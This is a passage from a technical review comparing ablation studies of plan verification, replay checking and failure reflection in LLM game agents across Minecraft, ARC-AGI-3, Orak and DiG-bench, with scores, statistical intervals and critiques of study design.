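The choice of planner made surprisingly little difference. Replacing the weakest planner with the strongest raised each agent's overall score by less than four points. On diamond tasks, JARVIS-1 scored between 8.1% and 10.3%, close to its 9.0% in 2023. The match is partly luck, because the two sets of tests differ in details such as the starting inventory. Still, GPT-5.5 must make far fewer mistakes in crafting plans than the models of 2023 did, so the scores should have changed much more if those mistakes had been the main obstacle.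 STEVE-1, which is as old as JARVIS-1, probably limits both agents.

JARVIS-1 led DEPS by 12 to 13 points with every planner, so the lead seems reliable, but these results don't explain it. *MineEvolve* describes JARVIS-1 as weak at using failures and strong at retrieving successful cases, which suggests that the lead came from its memory. If the rerun started from the released code, JARVIS-1 had no self-check.

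Other papers' versions of JARVIS-1 don't help on this point either. *BAR* (2025) compares its new planner, which reasons backwards from the goal, with JARVIS-1 running on GPT-4. It describes JARVIS-1 as finding the reason for a failure and correcting the plan, but doesn't mention checking the plan before acting on it.

The version of JARVIS in *MC-EvoBench* (2026), an audit of Minecraft agents that learn from experience, departs further from the original. It gives each sub-goal 120 game steps, or six seconds, before moving on. The planner writes a new plan when a new stage of the task begins. A failed step doesn't trigger an explanation here, so a score under the JARVIS name may have nothing to do with self-explain.

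### Adding a verifier one step at a time

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Metagent-P*, came closest to testing a check on its own. They added parts to their agent one at a time, with GPT-4 Turbo as the language model, and ran each version 30 times on five tasks. The tasks appear to be the five in the table, because the final scores match entries in the paper's full list of results. The average number of replanning rounds is in brackets.

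| Version | Crafting table | Wooden pickaxe | Stone pickaxe | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base agent | 80.3% (6.5) | 63.3% (10.2) | 46.7% (32.1) | 16.7% (44) | 0% |
| With a planner that uses past experience | 93.3% (2.2) | 83.3% (6.4) | 63.3% (21.4) | 43.3% (37.2) | 3.3% (44.9) |
| With a verifier as well | 100% (1.5) | 93.3% (4.6) | 83.3% (13.3) | 53.3% (21.8) | 16.0% (24.2) |
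| With a new reflector as well | 100% (1.5) | 96.7% (4.5) | 90.0% (9.6) | 56.7% (18.7) | 33.3% (22.1) |

On the diamond task, the verifier raised success from 3.3% to 16% and cut the replanning rounds by almost half. The paper describes this as a fourfold increase. In runs, it is one success against five. (Thirty runs can't give exactly 16%, so the figure is presumably 5 out of 30, or 16.7%.)

Thirty runs leave a wide margin of error. A standard way to calculate it is the Wilson interval, where *p* is the observed success rate, *n* the number of runs and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence:

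```
( p + z²/(2n) ± z · √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ) / (1 + z²/n)
```

With *p* = 0.167 and *n* = 30, the interval is (0.231 ± 0.148) / 1.128, or 7% to 34%. For one success in 30, it is about 1% to 17%, so the two intervals overlap. If the verifier made no difference, two sets of 30 runs would still differ by at least this much about one time in five.

Success also rose on each of the other four tasks, which strengthens the evidence that the verifier helped. In total, the agent succeeded in 86 of 150 runs without the verifier and in 104 of 150 with it. In a test that compares runs only within the same task, the probability of such a gap arising by chance is below 1%. The verifier very probably helped, but its effect on the diamond task could be anything from slight to large.

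The new reflector's gain of 9 successes over all five tasks, by contrast, could easily be chance. The reflector doubled the successes on the diamond task from 5 to 10, but added only 4 in the 120 runs of the other tasks.

Adding the verifier reduced replanning counts on every task, by 28% to 46%. The planner with past experience had already cut them by 15% to 66%. That earlier reduction fits the suspicion that JARVIS-1's memory accounts for at least part of its drop from six rounds to two or three.

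It isn't clear which runs these averages cover. The base agent has no figure for the diamond, apparently because it never succeeded, which suggests that the averages include only successful runs. But then the next version's figure of 44.9 rounds would come from a single run, which must have a whole number of rounds.

### How close the verifier is to self-check

The verifier in Metagent-P first compares an action with a set of stored rules, such as the rule that a stone pickaxe requires a crafting table, 3 cobblestone and 2 sticks. If no rule applies, GPT-4 judges whether the action is feasible. When an action isn't feasible, the planner receives the reason and revises the plan.

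GPT-4 writes these rules itself by stating the rule behind each of its verdicts. In response to a second prompt, it scores each rule for common sense, clarity and whether the agent could carry it out. Rules that score above 0.85 join the collection, which had 216 rules after 100 practice tasks. The verifier is therefore not fully independent of the planner. The program applies each stored rule the same way every time, which prevents slips, but if GPT-4 has a recipe wrong and also finds the wrong recipe plausible, the program will enforce the error.

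The verifier's prompt contains one action and one inventory, so unlike JARVIS-1's self-check, it can't find a shortage several steps ahead. A verifier of this kind could therefore produce a smaller or larger gain than self-check.

The ablation's design also limits what it can show about self-explain. All four versions, including the base agent, have a reflector, in which the language model reads the failure and suggests a correction. The last row of the table therefore compares a better reflector with a plain one. The researchers also added the parts in a fixed order, so they measured the verifier only in an agent that had a memory and the plain reflector.

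The new reflector starts when something looks wrong, such as too many replanning rounds. It scores the current plan by combining the language model's stated confidence with the plan's similarity to past cases. In one example, the agent is trying to make an iron pickaxe when its stone pickaxe breaks. The reflector detects this, and the planner adds a step to craft another stone pickaxe.

Zhou and colleagues counted what triggered the reflector over 30 runs at each of five difficulty levels. Changes in the environment caused 77% of the cases, and reasoning errors, such as trying to mine cobblestone without a wooden pickaxe, caused the rest. The team takes this as a sign that the verifier had already caught most reasoning errors. The paper doesn't report the same count for the agent without its verifier, which would have settled the question.

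The final agent's 33.3% on the diamond task is not comparable with JARVIS-1's 9.2% because their controllers are too different. The controller in Metagent-P accepts commands such as "find", "approach" and "dig down" to a given depth, while JARVIS-1's controller, STEVE-1, has to work from the image on the screen. On the other hand, Zhou and colleagues counted the agent's death as a failure, whereas JARVIS-1 could die and carry on.

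### Removing the judge or the explanation

The largest effect in any of these ablations comes from *Voyager* (2023), where GPT-4 judges each task after the agent attempts it. With this judge, the agent discovered 63 different items within 160 rounds of prompting. Without it, the number of items fell by 73%, which would leave about 17. The judge mattered more than the system's two other kinds of feedback, which were messages from the game and error reports from the agent's code.

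The 73% drop has little bearing on self-check, because the judgement comes too late to prevent a failure. It is more relevant to self-explain, which can't start until the agent knows that a step has failed. But the judge also gives advice, so the drop reflects the loss of both detection and diagnosis. It also comes from a small experiment, since the paper's main comparisons had only three runs per method.

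*VoyagerVision* (2025), which adds images to the same design, describes two kinds of fault that the judge can find. The agent may lack materials, such as the iron for a sword, or the task may be impossible, such as making a copper sword when the game has none. Judgments of the second kind can go out of date. Minecraft added copper swords in 2025, so a judge relying on the old rule would now reject a task that is possible.

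Voyager's experiments also compare it with Reflexion, which never made even a wooden tool in three runs of up to 160 rounds. The paper blames this on the vague goal, which was to explore and discover as much as possible. Reflexion also failed all three attempts at each of four specific goals, including a compass and a diamond pickaxe. GPT-4 broke these goals into sub-goals for Voyager and another rival, AutoGPT, but apparently not for Reflexion. These results suggest that an agent gains little from the lessons of failure if it has no plan to apply them to.

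A more recent test isolates the explanation better. The *MineEvolve* experiment on three kinds of feedback, whose averages appeared earlier, used the same planner, controller, rules for when to replan and budget of model calls for all three versions. The results by task group are:

| Source of the stored remedies | Iron | Redstone | Diamond | Armour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Success or failure only | 42.4% | 24.7% | 10.3% | 18.4% |
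| The model's own reflection | 46.9% | 26.8% | 11.9% | 20.4% |
| Structured record | 55.8% | 31.2% | 17.1% | 27.6% |

Reflection beat the bare report in all four groups, by 1.7 to 4.5 points. These gains are small, much smaller than the gap in 2023 between DEPS and the methods it was compared with. Part of that gap must have come from replanning itself, which all three versions here could do.

Adding the structured record raised the result from reflection by another 4 to 9 points. In a separate ablation, the agent used its stored lessons only when it wrote its first plan, and did not repair the plan after repeated failures. It did worse than the full system in every group.

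## Results in other games and with stronger models

A Minecraft planner can check its plan against recipes it has read about. In a game whose rules nobody has written down, a planner has nothing to check against until it has played. ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark of unfamiliar games mentioned earlier, tests this case. Each game shows a 64 × 64 grid of coloured cells and offers up to seven actions. The player gets no instructions and has to work out both the rules and the goal over six to ten levels of rising difficulty. The games are deterministic and every action does what the rules dictate, so a plan never fails because of an unreliable controller, as often happens in Minecraft.

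The benchmark scores an agent by how few actions it needs compared with people playing for the first time. For a game with *L* levels,

```
score = [ sum over completed levels of  l × min(1.15, (h/a)²) ] / (1 + 2 + … + L)
```

where *l* is the level's number, *h* the number of actions in the human baseline and *a* the agent's number. (A cap stops fast play on some levels from making up for levels the agent never finished.) An agent that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline gets a quarter of the credit for that level. One that completes only the first of six levels gets at most 1/21, or 4.76%. Exploratory moves count too, so an agent gains from testing its ideas anywhere other than in the real game.

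### Replaying the record

The agent in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* tests its ideas in a program it writes to imitate the game. It scored 58.1% on the 25 public games with GPT-5.5 and 41.3% with GPT-5.4, but it combined several mechanisms, and those scores couldn't separate them. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, rebuilt the agent in four versions, each adding something to the one before:

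- The textual agent keeps a written description of how the game works.
- The executable agent also keeps a program that imitates the game, and code that plans with it.
- The simplification agent also gets regular prompts to replace special cases in its program with general rules.
- The verification agent also has to give its program a fixed structure, and gets ready-made tools that test the program against everything recorded so far.

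All four run on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which shares only its name with the older model that planned for DEPS. They can all run code, so even the textual agent can write a throwaway script. After every lost attempt, each agent also gets a prompt to explain the failure and update its description of the game. The comparison therefore measures what checking adds to an agent that already has a form of self-explain.

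Replay verification works like this:

```
for each recorded attempt:
    state = RECONSTRUCT(first screen)
    if DRAW(state) differs from the first screen: report it
    for each recorded action:
        state, status = PROGRAM(state, action)
        if status or DRAW(state) differs from the record: report it
```

The drawn screen has to match the recorded one in every cell, apart from animation frames and the screens that end an attempt. Another tool tests whether the planning code can solve the already completed levels inside the program. The prompt tells the agent to run both tools after every change to the program, but nothing forces it to.

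Replay only goes over past actions, so it takes no new ones in the game. The older agent's plan executor tests the program on new actions by running a plan in the program and the game side by side until they differ. That agent's prompt told it to use the executor as early as possible. In the ablation, the executor is in the verification agent's folder, but no prompt mentions it. The results below therefore concern replay and its supporting structure, with no required check on the next move.

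### Scores and costs

Each agent played the 25 games once with each of two models, at two levels of reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers. The table shows the average score, followed by price-weighted token use in millions (in brackets).

| Model and effort | Textual | Executable | Simplification | Verification |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2% (81) | 33.5% (66) | 30.6% (127) | 39.2% (148) |
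| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7% (98) | 44.7% (104) | 53.1% (177) | 53.7% (204) |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9% (63) | 51.2% (54) | 58.4% (138) | 65.6% (205) |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5% (68) | 69.7% (74) | 73.1% (163) | 74.8% (222) |

The verification agent came first in every row. If the four versions were equally good, a given version would do that only once in 256 tries, so the advantage is probably real. But it is small in some rows, and the verification agent uses many more tokens. With GPT-5.5, switching from the textual agent to the verification agent at high effort added 6.8 points and more than tripled token use. Raising the textual agent's effort from high to extra high added 13.7 points and used only 8% more tokens.

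Writing the program did not reliably improve results by itself. With GPT-5.5, the textual agent beat the executable one at both effort levels. Simplification helped the executable agent in three settings but hurt it in the weakest setting, possibly because repeated rewriting damages a model of the game that is still partly wrong.

Each game was run only once, so the scores depend a lot on luck. With GPT-5.5 at extra-high effort, the verification agent scored 4.76% in one game where the textual agent scored 90.56%. Matching that score would have raised the verification agent's overall average by 3.4 points, about twice its lead over the runner-up. In a game-by-game comparison of Rodionov's results for that setting, the verification agent beat the textual agent in ten games, lost in ten and tied in five.

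Rodionov then ran a slightly updated textual and verification agent with the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Agent | Effort | Score | Levels unsolved (of 183) | Game actions | Tokens (millions) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Textual | extra high | 92.3% | 5 | not reported | 32 |
| Verification | extra high | 99.0% | 0 | 8,347 | 91 |
| Textual | maximum | 96.0% | 0 | 10,111 | 31 |
| Verification | maximum | 98.8% | 0 | 7,758 | 103 |

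The human baseline is 17,135 actions. At maximum effort, the textual agent completed every level without a required program, simplification or replay, and it used slightly fewer tokens than at the lower effort. The verification agent still used 23% fewer game actions, but 3.4 times as many tokens. That is a poor trade when tokens are the main expense, but it might well be worthwhile in a game where every action takes minutes.

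The update also included a prompt close to self-explain. If the agent loses an attempt after spending more than 50 further actions on a level, it has to look for evidence it overlooked, form a new hypothesis and state a different plan. When Rodionov added this prompt to the verification agent with GPT-5.5, the score rose from 74.8% to 82.0%. The gain is only weak evidence that the prompt helped, because the new version also had a faster game client and two single runs can differ by several points anyway.

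GPT-5.6 Sol was released after the public games, so its training data may include them. Rodionov hid the benchmark's name from the agents, but a model could still recognise a game from its screens.

### What a perfect replay leaves open

Agreement with the record is weaker than it sounds. In one ARC-AGI-3 game, ls20, the player carries a symbol to a goal on limited energy and can refuel at stations. Suppose the agent has used one station once. A program in which stations work forever reproduces that record exactly, and so does a program in which each station works once. Replay can't choose between them, because the two disagree only about a second visit, and the agent hasn't made one. (Stations work once.)

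Pan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic World Model*, measured how large this gap can be. Their agent writes small hypotheses about the game as code, and may not act again while any of them contradicts a recorded move. In ls20, the surviving hypotheses therefore fitted every recorded move, but they accepted only 67–70% of the valid moves on screens the agent had never seen. After the agent merged them into fewer, more general rules, they accepted more than 99%. This is better evidence for simplification than Rodionov's scores.

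A valid formal proof can still give a wrong result for the real game if the agent's learned rules are wrong. The same team took two levels of another game and set the action limit just below what a win requires. Their agent wrote a computer-checked proof that its learned rules allowed no win within the limit. The proofs were valid in all six runs, but in two runs the minimum number of actions they gave was wrong for the real game because the proof relied on a wrong rule. When told only that a win in fewer actions existed, the agent corrected its rules and found the right minimum.

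Replay protects what the agent has already learned. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that changed its program to identify which piece it was moving. The change improved predictions on the current level, but the program's agreement with the whole record fell from 97.7% to 65.2%. This agent had no replay tool, so it could not easily notice the drop. With the tool, the final program reproduced 99.6% of the record.

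### Stopping at the first wrong prediction

*Schema* separates two checks that Rodionov's design mixes together. Its agent writes a program that imitates the game, replays the record through it, searches it for a plan, and then carries out the plan one action at a time, stopping when a prediction fails. On one level of ls20, the program predicted that a key would stay orange, but the key turned blue. The replay tool showed that the program had predicted 138 of the 139 recorded moves correctly and identified the one it had missed. After the agent revised the program, it predicted all 139 correctly, and a search of 795 game states inside the program found a 15-step solution.

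Zeng and colleagues removed each part in turn, using Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten public games that take people the most actions.

| Version | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Full agent | 72.9% |
| No replay of the record | 62.3% |
| No search for plans inside the program | 59.2% |
| Written notes instead of a program | 58.8% |
| No stopping at a wrong prediction | 52.4% |

Removing the stop hurt results the most. Without it, 58% of the agent's actions came after a prediction had failed within the same plan. In one case the agent assumed it could reuse a refuelling station, carried on for 42 actions after the first wrong prediction, went back to the spent station and ran out of energy. Ten games are too few to rank the middle rows, but a drop of 20 points is large. The drop also suggests that Rodionov's ablation may understate how much checking can help, because none of its prompts told the agent to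 use the executor.

These agents also benefited more from a simulator than those in the foresight study described earlier, most of which did worse when given a perfect copy of the game. One likely reason is that a search procedure runs the simulations in *Schema*, so the model doesn't have to decide at every turn whether to look ahead.

The stop resembles self-explain more than self-check because it starts from a failure. The program's prediction shows exactly where the agent's beliefs differ from the game, whereas the Minecraft explainer has to infer this from an inventory, often minutes after the failure. Similarly, in the Minecraft experiments on feedback, a structured record of the failure helped more than reflection did.

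### Reflection and planning in other video games

*Orak* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tests two modules, reflection and planning, by switching them on and off in 12 well-known video games. In reflection, the model criticises its last action by comparing the game state before and after it. In planning, the model sets sub-tasks. Unlike self-explain, Orak's reflection runs at every step, even when nothing has failed. The table gives GPT-4o's scores in six of the games, as a percentage of the maximum.

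| Game | Neither | Reflection | Planning | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ace Attorney (courtroom drama) | 49.9 | 85.3 | 52.7 | 52.8 |
| Stardew Valley (farming) | 34.5 | 15.6 | 54.9 | 81.4 |
| StarCraft II (strategy) | 50.0 | 0.0 | 50.0 | 100.0 |
| Slay the Spire (cards) | 24.7 | 41.3 | 35.3 | 36.0 |
| Pokémon Red | 33.3 | 36.1 | 33.3 | 38.9 |
| Darkest Dungeon (role-playing) | 93.4 | 85.2 | 82.0 | 91.6 |

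No setting was best in every game. In Stardew Valley, reflection alone halved the score, while both modules together more than doubled it. Similarly, in the household tasks, using half of the loop could be worse than using none of it. In Ace Attorney, reflection alone gained 35 points, but adding planning removed nearly all of that gain. Many of these figures are rough. For example, the spread of the StarCraft results suggests that each setting was run for four matches, so "100" would mean four wins.

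Across all 12 games, GPT-4o with both the reflection and planning modules had an average rank of 2.2 among the eight combinations of model and modules, compared with about 3.3 with neither module. Llama 3.2 3B, a much smaller model, did best with reflection alone (5.6, against 6.4 with neither module), and adding planning made it worse. It scored zero in five games regardless of which modules it had. Park and colleagues suggest that extra modules complicate the prompt more than a small model can handle.

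Small models had similar trouble in a contest for ARC-AGI-3 agents that ran on open models. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, reports in *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026) that the third-placed entry could propose several actions and have a judge choose among them, and could restrict itself to reversible moves when it was unsure. Its best-scoring run had both features switched off. The winning team, which used a 27-billion-parameter model, found that hand-crafted tools made its agent worse.

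A reasoning model can also do by itself roughly what added planning code does. *How Much Heavy Lifting Can an Agent Harness Do?* (2026) describes a board-game agent made mostly of ordinary code. Explicit planning raised its win rate from 50% to 74% without any language-model calls. GPT-5 mini, which reasons before it answers, won 78% on its own, which is within the margin of error of the agent's 74%. The smaller GPT-5 nano won 30%, and Llama 4 Scout, which doesn't reason first, won no games. The agent also had a rule for deciding when to reflect and revise, but its results were mixed. The paper attributes this to a badly calibrated trigger, the same problem as a self-check with too many false alarms.

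### Checking inside the model's own reasoning

A model that reasons at length can test its own plan before it answers, if it can still see that reasoning on the next move. The official ARC-AGI-3 test originally discarded the reasoning after every action. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), researchers kept the reasoning and summarised old history instead of deleting it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used a sixth as many output tokens.

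Several teams have now run that model at maximum effort on the same 25 games, so their results can be lined up, though they come from different software and single runs:

| What surrounded GPT-5.6 Sol | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Official test, reasoning discarded | 13.3% |
| The same, with reasoning kept and history summarised | 38.3% |
| Codex (Zeng and colleagues) | 62.3% |
| Codex with a required written description (Rodionov's textual agent) | 96.0% |
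| Codex with program, simplification and replay (Rodionov's verification agent) | 98.8% |
| *Schema* | 96.7% |

Most of the gain appears without any imposed checks. The jump from plain Codex's 62.3% to the 96.0% of Rodionov's agent is surprising, because both agents could run code and keep notes. Rodionov's agent was also prompted to write down what it had learned and to explain each lost attempt, and it may have had a higher action limit. Since it did almost as well as Schema without Schema's checks, those checks can't explain all of Schema's 34-point advantage over plain Codex.

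*Reason to Play* (2026) also removed the models' earlier reasoning, in games that eight reasoning models had to learn by playing. DeepSeek V3.2 solved 65% of levels with access to its past reasoning and 18% with only its past actions. Qwen3.5-397B fell from 55% to 19%. The JARVIS-1 check has the same limitation, since its prompt contains the plan but not the reasoning behind it. A model checking the plan without that reasoning might catch an error the reasoning had led to, but it also has to work out again why each step is there.

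The best evidence that strong models can do without an imposed check comes from games that aren't public. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 62.7% on held-out games when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and up to 99.9% when its reasoning persisted between actions. It still scored 96.7% with reasoning effort set to "none", so the longer memory of the game probably mattered as much as the reasoning did. When ARC Prize gave it a place to run code, it wrote its own tools for each game. Nobody told it to verify anything, but in a maze with moving guards it chose to write a script that compared its predictions with what it saw.

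For the same model, an imposed check can still replace some of the reasoning. DiG-bench is a set of text games with hidden rules, in which players lose lives for wrong guesses. Zeng and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra on its 21 public games in *Schema* and in a basic loop that only shows the state and takes an action.

| Reasoning effort | Games won, basic loop | Games won, *Schema* |
| --- | --- | --- |
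| Medium | 11 | 19 |
| High | 16 | 20 |
| Maximum | 19 | 21 |

*Schema*'s lead over the basic loop shrinks from eight games to four and then two as effort rises, partly because neither can win more than 21. At medium effort, *Schema* matched the basic loop's result at maximum effort, and it lost 34 lives while the basic loop lost 96. Averaged over the three settings, it also cost about 15% less per level cleared. It spent more on early levels and less on later ones, where it could reuse rules it had already worked out. In Rodionov's results, by contrast, checking always cost more. The results may differ because the agents had to do different amounts of rewriting between levels.

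Tools alone don't produce this gain. Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues (2026) tested general-purpose coding agents on the 20 hardest of the 70 games in *DiG-bench*. Kimi K3, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5 did no better in these agents than in the basic loop. The agent that ran Opus 5 had scored 95.5% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, so a high score there doesn't guarantee success in other kinds of games.

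Battleday and colleagues also gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the rules of every game in plain language, without strategy advice. It won 69 of the 70 games, compared with 18 when it had to discover the rules. A Minecraft planner that has a recipe wrong has a smaller gap in its knowledge, since most of its other recipes are right. In the games Battleday and colleagues used, the model starts without knowing any rules, so a self-check before the first move would test the plan against guesses.
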